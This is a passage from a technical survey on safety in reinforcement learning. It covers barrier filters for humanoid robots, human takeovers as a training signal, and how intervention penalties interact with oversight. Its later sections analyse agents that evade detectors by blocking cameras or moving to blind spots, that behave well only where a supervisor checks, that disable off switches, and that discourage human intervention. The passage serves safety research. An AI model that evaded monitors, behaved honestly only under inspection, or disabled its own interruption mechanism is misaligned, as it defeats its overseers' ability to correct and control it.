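*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) uses CBF-RL to help a G1 keep its balance while carrying loads. Aaron Ames worked on both projects, so *HULK* is a successor to CBF-RL rather than an independent replication. The capture point is where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest, and *HULK*'s barrier value falls as this point moves away from the area that the robot's feet cover or are about to cover. In a simple model, the capture point lies v/√(g/z) ahead of the robot's centre of mass, where v is the robot's speed, g is gravity and z is the height of the centre of mass. At 0.5 metres per second and a height of 0.7 metres, that is 13 centimetres.

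In simulation, with 10 kilograms on each arm, the barrier reduced the average error in sideways speed from 0.257 to 0.142 metres per second. After a push, the capture point's greatest distance beyond the feet averaged 16 centimetres with the barrier and 25 without it. But when forces pulled at the robot's wrists as it walked, the robot followed speed and turning commands less accurately with the barrier. Each result comes from a single trained policy.

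In real-world tests, Dang and colleagues' robot ran a policy that had learned by imitating two teacher policies, only one of which had trained with the barrier. The robot completed 17 of 18 trials of pushing or pulling a cart and carrying objects, more than with any of the three competing controllers. These trials can't isolate the barrier's effect because they didn't include a version without it. Dang and colleagues state that the barrier provides no safety guarantee while the robot runs.

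Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, adapted both parts of the CBF-RL penalty but kept the filter on. They retrained two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, which make a humanoid follow a reference motion. Their filter can relax a constraint when it finds no way to satisfy all of them, so they also penalized this relaxation. The table shows the percentage of time that constraints were violated in simulated tests, all with the filter on.

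| Retraining | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.75 | 20.45 |
| With the filter | 19.31 | 14.20 |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.48 | 13.38 |
| With the filter and information about the constraint | 5.01 | 12.40 |
| With the filter, penalties and information | 1.71 | 11.27 |

The penalties helped much more on TWIST2 when the policy also received information about the nearest constraint, such as its distance and the actions that would violate it. To explain this, Mohnot and colleagues give the example of a ball that may be just to the left or just to the right of a robot's hand. If the policy's inputs are the same in both cases, a penalty can't teach it which way to move. The same problem would affect a policy that has to run without its filter. The G1 that avoided obstacles could locate them with its camera, but a policy without such a sensor could reduce its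 penalty only by being more cautious everywhere.

On a real G1 reaching toward a basketball, retraining with all three elements reduced TWIST2's time in violation from 47 to 8 percent. The comparison policy, retrained without the filter, thrashed so violently that operators stopped five of its ten trials, while they stopped none of the filter-trained policy's ten. With SONIC, violations fell from 7.6 to 5.2 percent, and operators didn't have to stop either version.

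These trials also weaken one of the original reasons for removing the filter. Yang and colleagues argued that humanoids have too little computing power and too much sensor noise to run a filter. Mohnot and colleagues ran theirs 50 times a second on the G1, and *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applies one to another humanoid, the Unitree H1. But sensing remains a problem, because Mohnot and colleagues used a motion-capture system to locate the robot and the ball, and a robot on outdoor stairs would not have one.

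## Human takeovers as the training signal

A human supervisor can stop a car because the scene looks wrong, without needing a barrier formula. But a person's override is harder to interpret as a training signal than a safety filter's.

The timing of human takeovers can make it difficult to penalize the right action. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) observe in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* that people usually take over some time after the mistake. Suppose a car drifts toward the kerb and has just begun to steer back when its supervisor grabs the wheel. A penalty at that moment would fall on the correction instead of the drift.

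A takeover can also express a preference. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) interpret it as dissatisfaction with the agent, whether its action was unsafe or merely poor. The car that Li and colleagues trained tended to pass other vehicles on the right, which resembled its supervisor's preference. An agent that learns to avoid takeovers may therefore learn a person's habits along with the safety constraint.

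Supervisors also make mistakes, and they may disagree about when to step in. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the discounted probability of failure while the human and the agent drive together. Its main part is (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), where ε is the person's rate of unsafe actions, κ is the rate at which the person lets the agent's unsafe actions pass, and γ is the discount factor. If ε and κ are each 0.001 and γ is 0.99, this part alone is 0.2. The bound doesn't cover the agent driving alone.

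### A person, then a learned blocker

An agent may need millions of steps to learn a task, too many for a person to watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person supervise only the start of training. Two of the researchers took this role, watching slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and replaced the reward with a penalty.

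The program recorded which actions the person blocked, and a neural network called the blocker learned to make the same decisions. The blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed, and the agent was still penalized for blocked attempts. Saunders and colleagues set the blocker to favor false alarms over missed catastrophes, but kept false alarms few enough that the agent could still learn the game.

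| Game | Outcome defined as a catastrophe | Result under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without supervision, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and in Road Runner it died 0.005 times per frame, 50 times as often as with supervision. The Road Runner result in the table comes from an improved blocker, because the agent had learned to get past an earlier version. Players can avoid all three types of catastrophe at the last moment, so the supervisors needed no skill at the games.

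Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the human phase. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the three games, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than any reward an agent could get in an episode.

Forgetting appears to have caused the failures in Pong. An agent that had mastered the game under the blocker still proposed the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. The rate fell to 0.003 per episode when the researchers stopped updating the network, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its most probable action. While updates continued, the probability of the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives penalties for entering it, so further training can overwrite what it learned. A test with the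 blocker removed therefore applies only to the policy at the time of the test.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 observations and 120 catastrophes, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimate at least a year of supervision.

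*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to dangers that an agent can't avoid at the last moment. The system simulates several steps of the agent's policy, and a learned blocker checks the predicted path. The decision to intervene depends on the path predicted from the current state rather than on one bad action, so the system penalizes the state. The penalty grows with the blocker's estimate of the danger, and a larger multiplier applies once the estimate passes a chosen bound.

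### HACO and the takeover cost

Li and colleagues call their method human-AI copilot optimization, or HACO. The agent drives a simulated car and gets no reward from the environment, neither points for progress nor deductions for collisions. It learns from a supervisor at a steering wheel, who can take over at any time and show it what to do. The policy maximizes

Q(s, a) + αH − Q_int(s, a),

where Q is a substitute for the missing reward, H measures how varied the policy's actions are, and α is the weight on that variety. The last term, Q_int, estimates the cost of present and future takeovers.

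Training changes Q in two ways. When the person replaces the agent's action a with a_h, the algorithm raises the value of a_h and lowers the value of a. On every step, it also moves the value of the executed action toward the discounted value of the next state, plus a bonus for variety. This spreads the value of the person's actions back to the actions that led to them.

The cost of a takeover depends on the angle θ between the two actions:

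c = 1 − cos θ = 1 − (a · a_h)/(‖a‖ ‖a_h‖).

The table writes an action as a pair of numbers, steering and acceleration, with negative acceleration for braking.

| Agent's action | Person's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, (0, 1) | Brake hard, (0, −1) | 2 |
| Accelerate, (0, 1) | Steer only, (1, 0) | 1 |
| Brake gently, (0, −0.1) | Brake hard, (0, −1) | 0 |

The last row shows how the formula treats late takeovers. If the car is already braking when the person steps in, it receives no penalty. The disadvantage is that it also receives no penalty for braking far too gently, because the formula compares only the direction of the actions, not their size.

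HACO charges the cost only on the first step of each takeover, since that is the action the person rejected. The separate value function then spreads the cost to earlier actions:

Q_int(s, a) = c + γ · (average of Q_int(s′, a′)).

With γ = 0.99, a cost of 2 incurred 50 steps ahead adds about 1.2 to the cost of the current action. A turn toward the kerb can therefore have a high cost even if the person doesn't react until seconds later.

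Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 simulated road scenes and tested it on 50 others with no supervisor, so the test is a removal test. They compared HACO with two versions of the off-policy algorithm SAC, one with a fixed penalty for collisions and one with the Lagrangian method. HG-DAgger and IWR learn by imitating a person's takeovers.

| Driver | Training steps | Violations in training | Success rate in test | Violations per test episode |
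|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | about 1,840 | 73% | 0.72 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Human | none | none | 98% | 0.16 |

Training HACO took 30,000 steps and about 50 minutes, and the human driver was in control for 8,316 of those steps. HACO matched the best SAC agent's success rate with about a ninetieth of the accidents in training, but it had about five times as many violations per episode as the human driver. It learned from the takeovers to reach its destination much more reliably than to avoid collisions.

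In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO reached its destination in 35 percent of test episodes after 8,000 training steps. PPO had the same success rate after 500,000 steps, but with 80.84 violations, compared with 11.84 for HACO.

HACO's agents also drove more slowly than the agents trained on a reward, and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down. The way people intervened restricted how the agent drove, even when nobody was supervising it.

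### The parked car and the car at the road edge

Li and colleagues changed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version | Test return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 349.25 | 83% |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 220.03 | 39.7% |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 23.23 | 0% |
| No takeover cost | 84.77 | 0% |

With a constant penalty, the car stayed at its starting point. Under the angle formula, a car can reduce the penalty by acting more like its supervisor, even if the supervisor still takes over, whereas it can reduce a constant penalty only by causing fewer takeovers. Late takeovers make this harder, because a good correction gets the same penalty as the mistake before it. Li and colleagues believe that this mistiming kept the agent from learning to drive correctly.

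The objective explains why the car then tended to stand still. Moving risks takeovers, which raises Q_int, and no reward for progress offsets this. Only the substitute value Q can favour driving, and if the expected penalty for takeovers exceeds the gain in Q, the best policy is to stay put. The imaginary car with two false alarms per trip parked for the same reason when its penalty was too high. A supervisor could penalize standing still by taking over whenever the car stalled, but the takeovers in this run evidently did not have that effect.

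Without a penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight toward the edge of the road. In training, the supervisor would take the wheel there and steer it back. HACO then raised the value of the supervisor's action, and its updates passed some of that value back to the actions that had brought the car to the edge. HACO also lowered the value of the action the supervisor overrode, but apparently not by enough to cancel this effect. Li and colleagues explain that Q describes the human and the agent driving together, so the agent can raise it by getting the human to drive. In the test, nobody took over, and the car left the road.

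The agent's success depends heavily on the supervisor's style. The agent is penalized only at the first step of each takeover, so it receives few penalties from a person who steps in rarely and then drives for a long time. Switching to this style was enough to cut the success rate by more than half.

Each of these variations was trained only once. Huang and colleagues repeated all three in the HAIM-DRL study, also once each, and again one car stayed parked and another drove to the boundary. Their figures are so close to the originals, including the same 39.7 percent success rate for longer takeovers, that it is hard to tell how much independent support they add.

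HAIM-DRL keeps HACO's takeover cost and adds a cost for disturbing the traffic behind. A standard car-following model predicts how the agent's action will change the average speed of the vehicles behind it. In tests without a supervisor, HAIM-DRL succeeded in 85 percent of episodes and HACO in 83 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. HAIM-DRL needed 7,759 human steps in training, compared with 8,369 for HACO in the same study. Its clearest advantage was a traffic disturbance rate about half of HACO's after 20,000 steps.

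### Interventions as the only reward

HACO learns both from when a person takes over and from the action they demonstrate. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) base the reward only on when the person intervenes. The step just before an intervention earns −1 and every other step earns 0. They argue that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, if a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, an agent that imitates the driver learns to do the same, while an agent that tries to prevent interventions has a reason to avoid the situation.

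This works only if the timing of interventions depends on how well the agent is doing the task. Luo and colleagues model a supervisor with two separate abilities: a policy for making corrections, which may be poor, and a value function for judging actions, which may be much better. The supervisor intervenes with probability β, typically 0.95, when

Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ,

where Q_ref is the supervisor's value function and δ is the shortfall that the supervisor tolerates. Otherwise the probability is 1 − β, so with β = 0.95 the supervisor raises a false alarm on 5 percent of acceptable steps. These false alarms affect all acceptable actions equally, so they give the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

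The simulated experiments used supervisors with different levels of skill. The next table gives some of the scores, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. As before, HG-DAgger learns by imitating the corrections.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
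| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF agents did far better than their weakest supervisors when the interventions depended on the value function. With random interventions they usually did much worse, which supports the assumption about timing. The score of 75 for hopping suggests that timing is not the only source of information, since the algorithm also trains on the supervisor's actions and a small set of initial data. Luo and colleagues found that a less accurate value function led to a worse policy. In these experiments, the supervisor's judgment provided much of the information that would otherwise come from a task reward.

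RLIF also worked with a real person supervising a robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 percent of the time after seven rounds.

A theorem in the paper limits how far an agent that maximizes the intervention reward can fall short of the best return V*:

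V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

Here V_ref is the return of the policy behind the supervisor's judgment, V_exp is the return of the supervisor's corrections, and ε measures how often the agent disagrees with them. With a best return of 100, a V_ref of 90 and a V_exp of 60, the first term is 10. The corresponding bound for imitation depends only on the corrections, so its first term is 40. The theorem assumes that the supervisor would accept both the reference policy and the corrections. Because it compares upper bounds, it doesn't prove that RLIF will beat imitation on every task.

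A constant penalty worked in RLIF, but in HACO it left the car parked. RLIF penalizes the step before the intervention, which allows for a short delay in intervening. More importantly, its simulated supervisors also intervene when the agent makes too little progress, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by doing nothing. If a supervisor intervenes only to prevent accidents, an agent with no other reward has no reason to do the task. Takeovers that also reflect the supervisor's preferences are a less precise measure of danger, but those preferences allow takeovers to serve as the only reward.

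### The supervisor's time

Recent work focuses more on the burden takeovers place on the person. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a study of real-world driving, warns that constant oversight makes such training hard to deploy at scale.

 

The number of takeovers only partly measures the burden on the person. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control in city navigation, measures the share of time under human control separately from the frequency of takeovers. In simulated tests on 29 scenarios, longer takeovers made new ones less frequent but increased the person's total driving time. A penalty applied once per takeover would therefore fall even though the person was driving more.

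Limiting the person's time can also hurt performance. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), which trains a driving system partly by imitation, varied the maximum number of frames that a person could control. With a limit of 1,500 frames, performance dropped significantly, possibly below that of the system the training was meant to improve. The paper suggests that this happened because the system had too little human data to predict correctly when a person would take over.

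Some designs schedule the person's help. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), experts correct a simulated car's steering at regular intervals, for a fixed number of steps each time and up to a total limit. This makes the workload predictable, but the timing of a correction no longer indicates whether the car has made a mistake. Penalizing these interventions would resemble RLIF's random-intervention condition.

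Other researchers try to allow for the supervisor's mistakes. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that even experts become tired or distracted. Their method compares the person's action with one from a traffic model and carries out whichever has the higher estimated value, so the traffic model sets a minimum standard when human feedback gets worse. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) instead simulates drivers with cognitive limits just after a takeover. Designers could use such a model to test a penalty with imperfect simulated supervisors before involving real ones.

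*UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of the supervisor's job to a second learning agent. This agent decides when to intervene in a robot's actions, what to do instead and when to return control, though a person can still take over as a last resort. Unlike the blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained before handing over supervision, the second agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy. If a designer penalized its interventions, the same proposed action could go unpenalized early in training but incur a penalty later.

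## Whether the agent learns the constraint or learns to avoid the detector

An agent pays an intervention penalty only for the violations that the detector catches. It can therefore lower the penalty in three ways:

- It can stop the dangerous behaviour.
- It can move the behaviour to places or moments that the detector covers badly.
- It can change the information that reaches the detector, for instance by blocking a camera.

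The designer wants the agent to stop the unsafe behavior, but other responses also reduce the number of overrides, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. The agent doesn't need to understand the detector to evade it. If an action happens to lead to fewer overrides and more reward, training makes that action more likely.

### When stopping is the only way that pays

Suppose the warehouse robot gains 6 points in saved time each time it cuts across a pedestrian walkway. A shield with a camera stops the crossings it detects, so the robot gains nothing on those and receives a penalty L. The camera detects 90 percent of crossings in the main hall and 10 percent in a back aisle, but the robot loses 2 points by driving there. It can also park a pallet in front of the camera, which hides every crossing but loses it 4 points. The table gives the robot's average gain per crossing.

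| Behaviour | L = 0 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off the walkway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross in the main hall | 0.6 | −8.4 | −17.4 | −44.4 |
| Cross in the back aisle | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Block the camera and cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even without a penalty, the robot does best in the back aisle, because an override takes away the shortcut. Once the penalty L passes 14, blocking the camera is the best option, however large the penalty gets. If the robot could not block the camera, any penalty above 34 would make it stay off the walkway.

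In general, let g be the gain from an undetected violation, and let d be the lowest detection probability that the agent can bring about. If evasion costs nothing extra, stopping is the best option when

L > g(1 − d)/d.

With g = 6, the penalty must exceed 0.67 if d is 0.9, 54 if d is 0.1, and 5,994 if d is 0.001. If d is zero, no penalty is large enough. The agent can therefore learn the constraint even when the detector misses many violations, as long as the agent can't influence which ones it misses. A much more accurate detector can fail if it has a single blind spot that the agent can exploit.

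The theorem in *The Oversight Game* avoids this problem by penalizing every unsafe action the agent carries out, detected or not. An intervention penalty can apply only to actions the detector catches.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small test worlds in which agents can get reward in ways the designer didn't want. In one, an agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 at its goal. It also loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN), and both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. If the agents had been unable to tell whether the supervisor was present, they would have lost an average of 15 points for taking the shortcut, so it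 would have been worth taking only if it saved more than 15 steps. The paper therefore suggests random inspections.

In another of their worlds, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. It can water the plants, or it can step onto a cell with a bucket, which covers its sensors and makes every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. An agent could defeat a detector the same way if the detector relied on sensors the agent could cover.

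### A decision process in which the layer can change the action

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual states, actions and rewards:

P_A(a | π, s),

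the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. Without a safety layer, this is simply the probability that the policy gives to a. With action masking, it is the masked policy's probability for a.

The function depends on the whole policy, not only on what the policy proposes in the current state. It can therefore describe a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere or inspects its neural network's activations before letting it act.

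Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that such a layer can create. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that lead to situations where the layer interferes less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that get past the layer at the current step, such as a neural network that falsely appears interpretable to an overseer.

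Despite its name, the adversarial policy incentive also covers an agent that simply chooses actions the layer allows. An intervention penalty depends on this incentive, because the designer wants the agent to adjust its proposals until they pass the check. It is hard to create the incentive without also rewarding policies that only look acceptable.

Langlois and Everitt use a causal diagram to find out which incentives are possible. They trace how the layer affects the reward directly, by changing actions, and indirectly, because training adapts the policy to the layer. The agent can have a policy incentive if these two paths first meet at the executed action, and a state incentive if they first meet at a later state. *Discovering Agents* (2022) analyses the same process and adds that ignoring how the override works is generally suboptimal for an agent.

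### Four algorithms and what they ignore

Many algorithms nevertheless ignore overrides, because they don't maximize reward directly. Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Three of them record the executed action and move its value toward r + γQ(s′, a′), but each uses a different next action a′. Two of these three are versions of Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Response to overrides |
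|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest value | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the policy, before any override | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action executed next, after any override | Allows for later overrides but not for one at the current step |
| Evolution strategies | None, since the method compares the total reward of whole policies | Allows for all of them |

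Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen by any source, ignores overrides because its update assumes the agent will be free to take the best action in the next state. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without the layer, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa also converges to that policy. Neither algorithm gives the agent an incentive to hide from the layer or get past it.

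Empirical Sarsa has the state incentive but not the policy incentive, and sometimes it can't settle on any policy. In one counterexample, the layer replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. While the policy chooses that action only some of the time, the action has the highest value, so training makes it more likely. Once the policy always chooses it, the override reduces its value to −0.8, while another action is worth 2.

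Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward. They encourage an agent both to learn the constraint and to avoid the detector, because they favour any policy that earns more reward, whatever the reason.

### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task with three states. In the first, Choice, the agent decides whether to do a job in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). On 10 percent of episodes, it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

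| State | Reward for Complete | Reward for Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 |
| Real | 2 | 3 |

The agent can also abort in any state, which ends the episode with a reward of −3. When the agent enters Real, a supervisor first runs its policy in Sim. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. Otherwise the supervisor lets the agent act freely in Real.

Each algorithm trained in 100 independent runs of 10 million steps, and its policy was the same in every run. The next table shows these policies, with an honest policy for comparison. The last two columns follow from the rewards and the 10 percent switches. For example, the policy from evolution strategies earns 3 in 90 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, an average of 2.7.

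| Algorithm | Choice | Sim | Real | Average return | Overrides per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 0 |
| Honest policy (none learned it) | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 | 0 |

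Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa began with the honest policy because of the program's tie-breaking order, and training led them to policies that earned less. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the real job, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa learned that the supervisor would stop it there, so it exploited the simulation instead, where there was no oversight.

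Evolution strategies needed far more training data than the other algorithms but found the policy with the highest reward. That policy completes the job in simulation, where the supervisor checks its behaviour, but exploits the flaw in reality, where nobody checks. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

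### Adding a penalty to the experiment

Langlois and Everitt did not test an intervention penalty, but we can calculate its effect from their rewards. A penalty of L per override lowers each policy's return by L times its number of overrides per episode. With L = 10, the Q-learning policy's return falls from −2.6 to −11.6, and the empirical Sarsa policy's falls from 0.6 to −0.4. The policy that complies only in simulation stays at 2.7 and the honest policy stays at 1.8, because the supervisor never overrides either of them.

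An algorithm that maximizes total reward would therefore still select the deceptive policy over the honest one, since the deceptive policy earns 0.9 more for every value of L. The penalty gives an agent a reason to behave well only in simulation.

A removal test could also miss this if the supervisor only recorded the interventions it would have made, because it would record none for either policy. To tell the policies apart, an observer would need a separate record of what the agent did in Real.

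Checking the real job directly would change the result. Suppose the supervisor also caught each attempt to exploit it with probability p and forced the agent to abort. Exploiting would then earn 3(1 − p) − (3 + L)p on average, compared with 2 for completing the job, so honesty would pay when

p > 1/(6 + L).

Without a penalty, the supervisor would have to catch at least one attempt in six, but with a penalty of 94, catching one in a hundred would be enough. A penalty can make up for rare inspections, but only if the inspections cover the behaviour in question.

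### How charging the proposal ends Q-learning's indifference

The penalty also changes which algorithms respond to oversight. In the experiment, the Q-learning agent explored with random actions 10 percent of the time. On about one in 15 visits to Real, the simulated action was therefore something other than Exploit, and the supervisor let the agent through. In Real, the agent thus recorded a reward of 3 for Exploit on the few occasions when it was carried out, and −3 for Abort on all the others. Exploit keeps a value of 3, so Real looks like the best place to go.

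Now suppose the algorithm records the proposed action and subtracts L for each override. The failures count against Exploit as well, and its average value in Real becomes

(3 − 14(3 + L))/15 ≈ −2.6 − 0.93L.

Sim is still worth 1, so the agent now chooses Sim and exploits the flaw there. It no longer ignores the supervisor, and has learned to avoid the place where the supervisor can intervene, as empirical Sarsa did.

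The agent still has no reason to become honest. Proposing Complete in Real would bring the same penalties, because the supervisor reacts to what the policy does in Sim. In Sim, exploiting the flaw earns 1 and completing the job earns nothing. None of the agent's records connects its choice in Sim with the overrides in Real.

In this example, recording the proposal ends the agent's indifference even when L is zero, because each forced abort already loses the agent 3 points. If an override doesn't reduce the agent's task reward, only the penalty can end the indifference.

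Langlois and Everitt point out that if Q-learning observes the action before the layer changes it, it treats the override as part of the environment and learns to allow for it. They add that this works only if the override depends only on what the policy would do in the current state. An ordinary shield meets this condition, but a supervisor who first tests the policy in simulation does not.

### The off switch and the whisky

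In another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, the agent can disable the override mechanism. A robot must pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. It has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted in the corridor, which forces it to stand still for the rest of the episode and lose a point at every step. The robot can take a longer route to press a button that disables the interruptions.

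A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. To get this result from Rainbow, Leike and colleagues had to change their program slightly so that it learned from the executed action instead of the proposed one.

Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with their four algorithms and also used a modified version of another task, in which a robot can drink whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gives a small immediate reward but makes most of the robot's later actions random.

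| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved correctly in both tasks. Algorithms that ignore changes to their actions leave the off switch alone but overlook the damage that whisky does to their control, while those that account for such changes avoid the whisky but disable the switch. Designers can get the right behaviour in both tasks by recording the executed action for the off switch and the proposed action for the whisky.

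Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it behaved like Q-learning, which is off-policy. This result also corrected an earlier explanation. Leike and colleagues' experiments had suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy algorithms respond to them.

These findings don't carry over directly to PPO, which many experiments with intervention penalties use. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, on a task in which the layer favoured the actions to which the policy gave the lowest probability. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work.

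### Agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption

An intervention penalty teaches an agent to avoid interventions, which researchers who study off switches have often wanted to prevent. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask how an operator can repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to prevent or cause interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes this as part of corrigibility, the larger problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

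Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that takes the interruptions into account will stay inside. The designer still considers the outside job more important and wants the robot to attempt it.

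Adding a penalty L for each interruption would make this worse. The average trip outside would then earn 0.5 − 0.5L, so the robot would have even more reason to stay in, even though it did nothing wrong by going out.

To exclude such effects, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Their corrected version, Safe-Sarsa, learns from the next action the policy would have chosen, as virtual Sarsa does.

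Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They say it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and give methods that search directly for a good policy as an example. Evolution strategies are one such method, and the version that Langlois and Everitt tested disabled its off switch.

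The proof for Q-learning also requires the probability of interruption to start lower and rise toward 1, because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation can't find out what its own actions would have led to there. One schedule that satisfies the proof could interrupt the agent 90 percent of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99 percent after 10,000. The guarantee doesn't cover a shield that keeps a robot from falling down a staircase, because the shield can't let a tenth of the falls happen.

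### Why the two aims conflict

An intervention penalty makes overrides matter to an agent that might otherwise have ignored them. Krasowski and colleagues recommended penalizing the proposed action, and recording that penalty ends Q-learning's indifference to overrides. The agent then has a reason to propose safer actions, but it may also have a reason to avoid or disable whatever is overriding it.

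*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) explains how a robot could learn to block its stop button without knowing that the button exists. During exploration, the robot happens to stand in front of the button or lock a door. Because nobody can then stop it, the trial lasts longer and the robot earns more reward, which makes it more likely to do the same thing again.

Riedl and Harrison consider giving the agent extra reward during an interruption to compensate for what it loses, but the right amount is hard to calculate. If the compensation is too small, the agent still has a reason to block the button that interrupts it. An intervention penalty lowers the reward further and strengthens that reason. They instead propose connecting an interrupted robot's sensors and controls to a simulation, where it keeps earning reward while a person moves its body to safety.

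An agent can also learn to discourage a person from intervening. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. But he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind him. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more by keeping up its speed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam can still brake but is afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

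Neither car receives a penalty for Adam's interventions in this example. The lost time alone makes tailgating attractive, and a takeover penalty shared by both cars would make it more attractive. For agents that learn separately, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose removing the interrupted steps from the training data. An intervention penalty couldn't work with this method, because the removed steps are the ones that carry the penalty.

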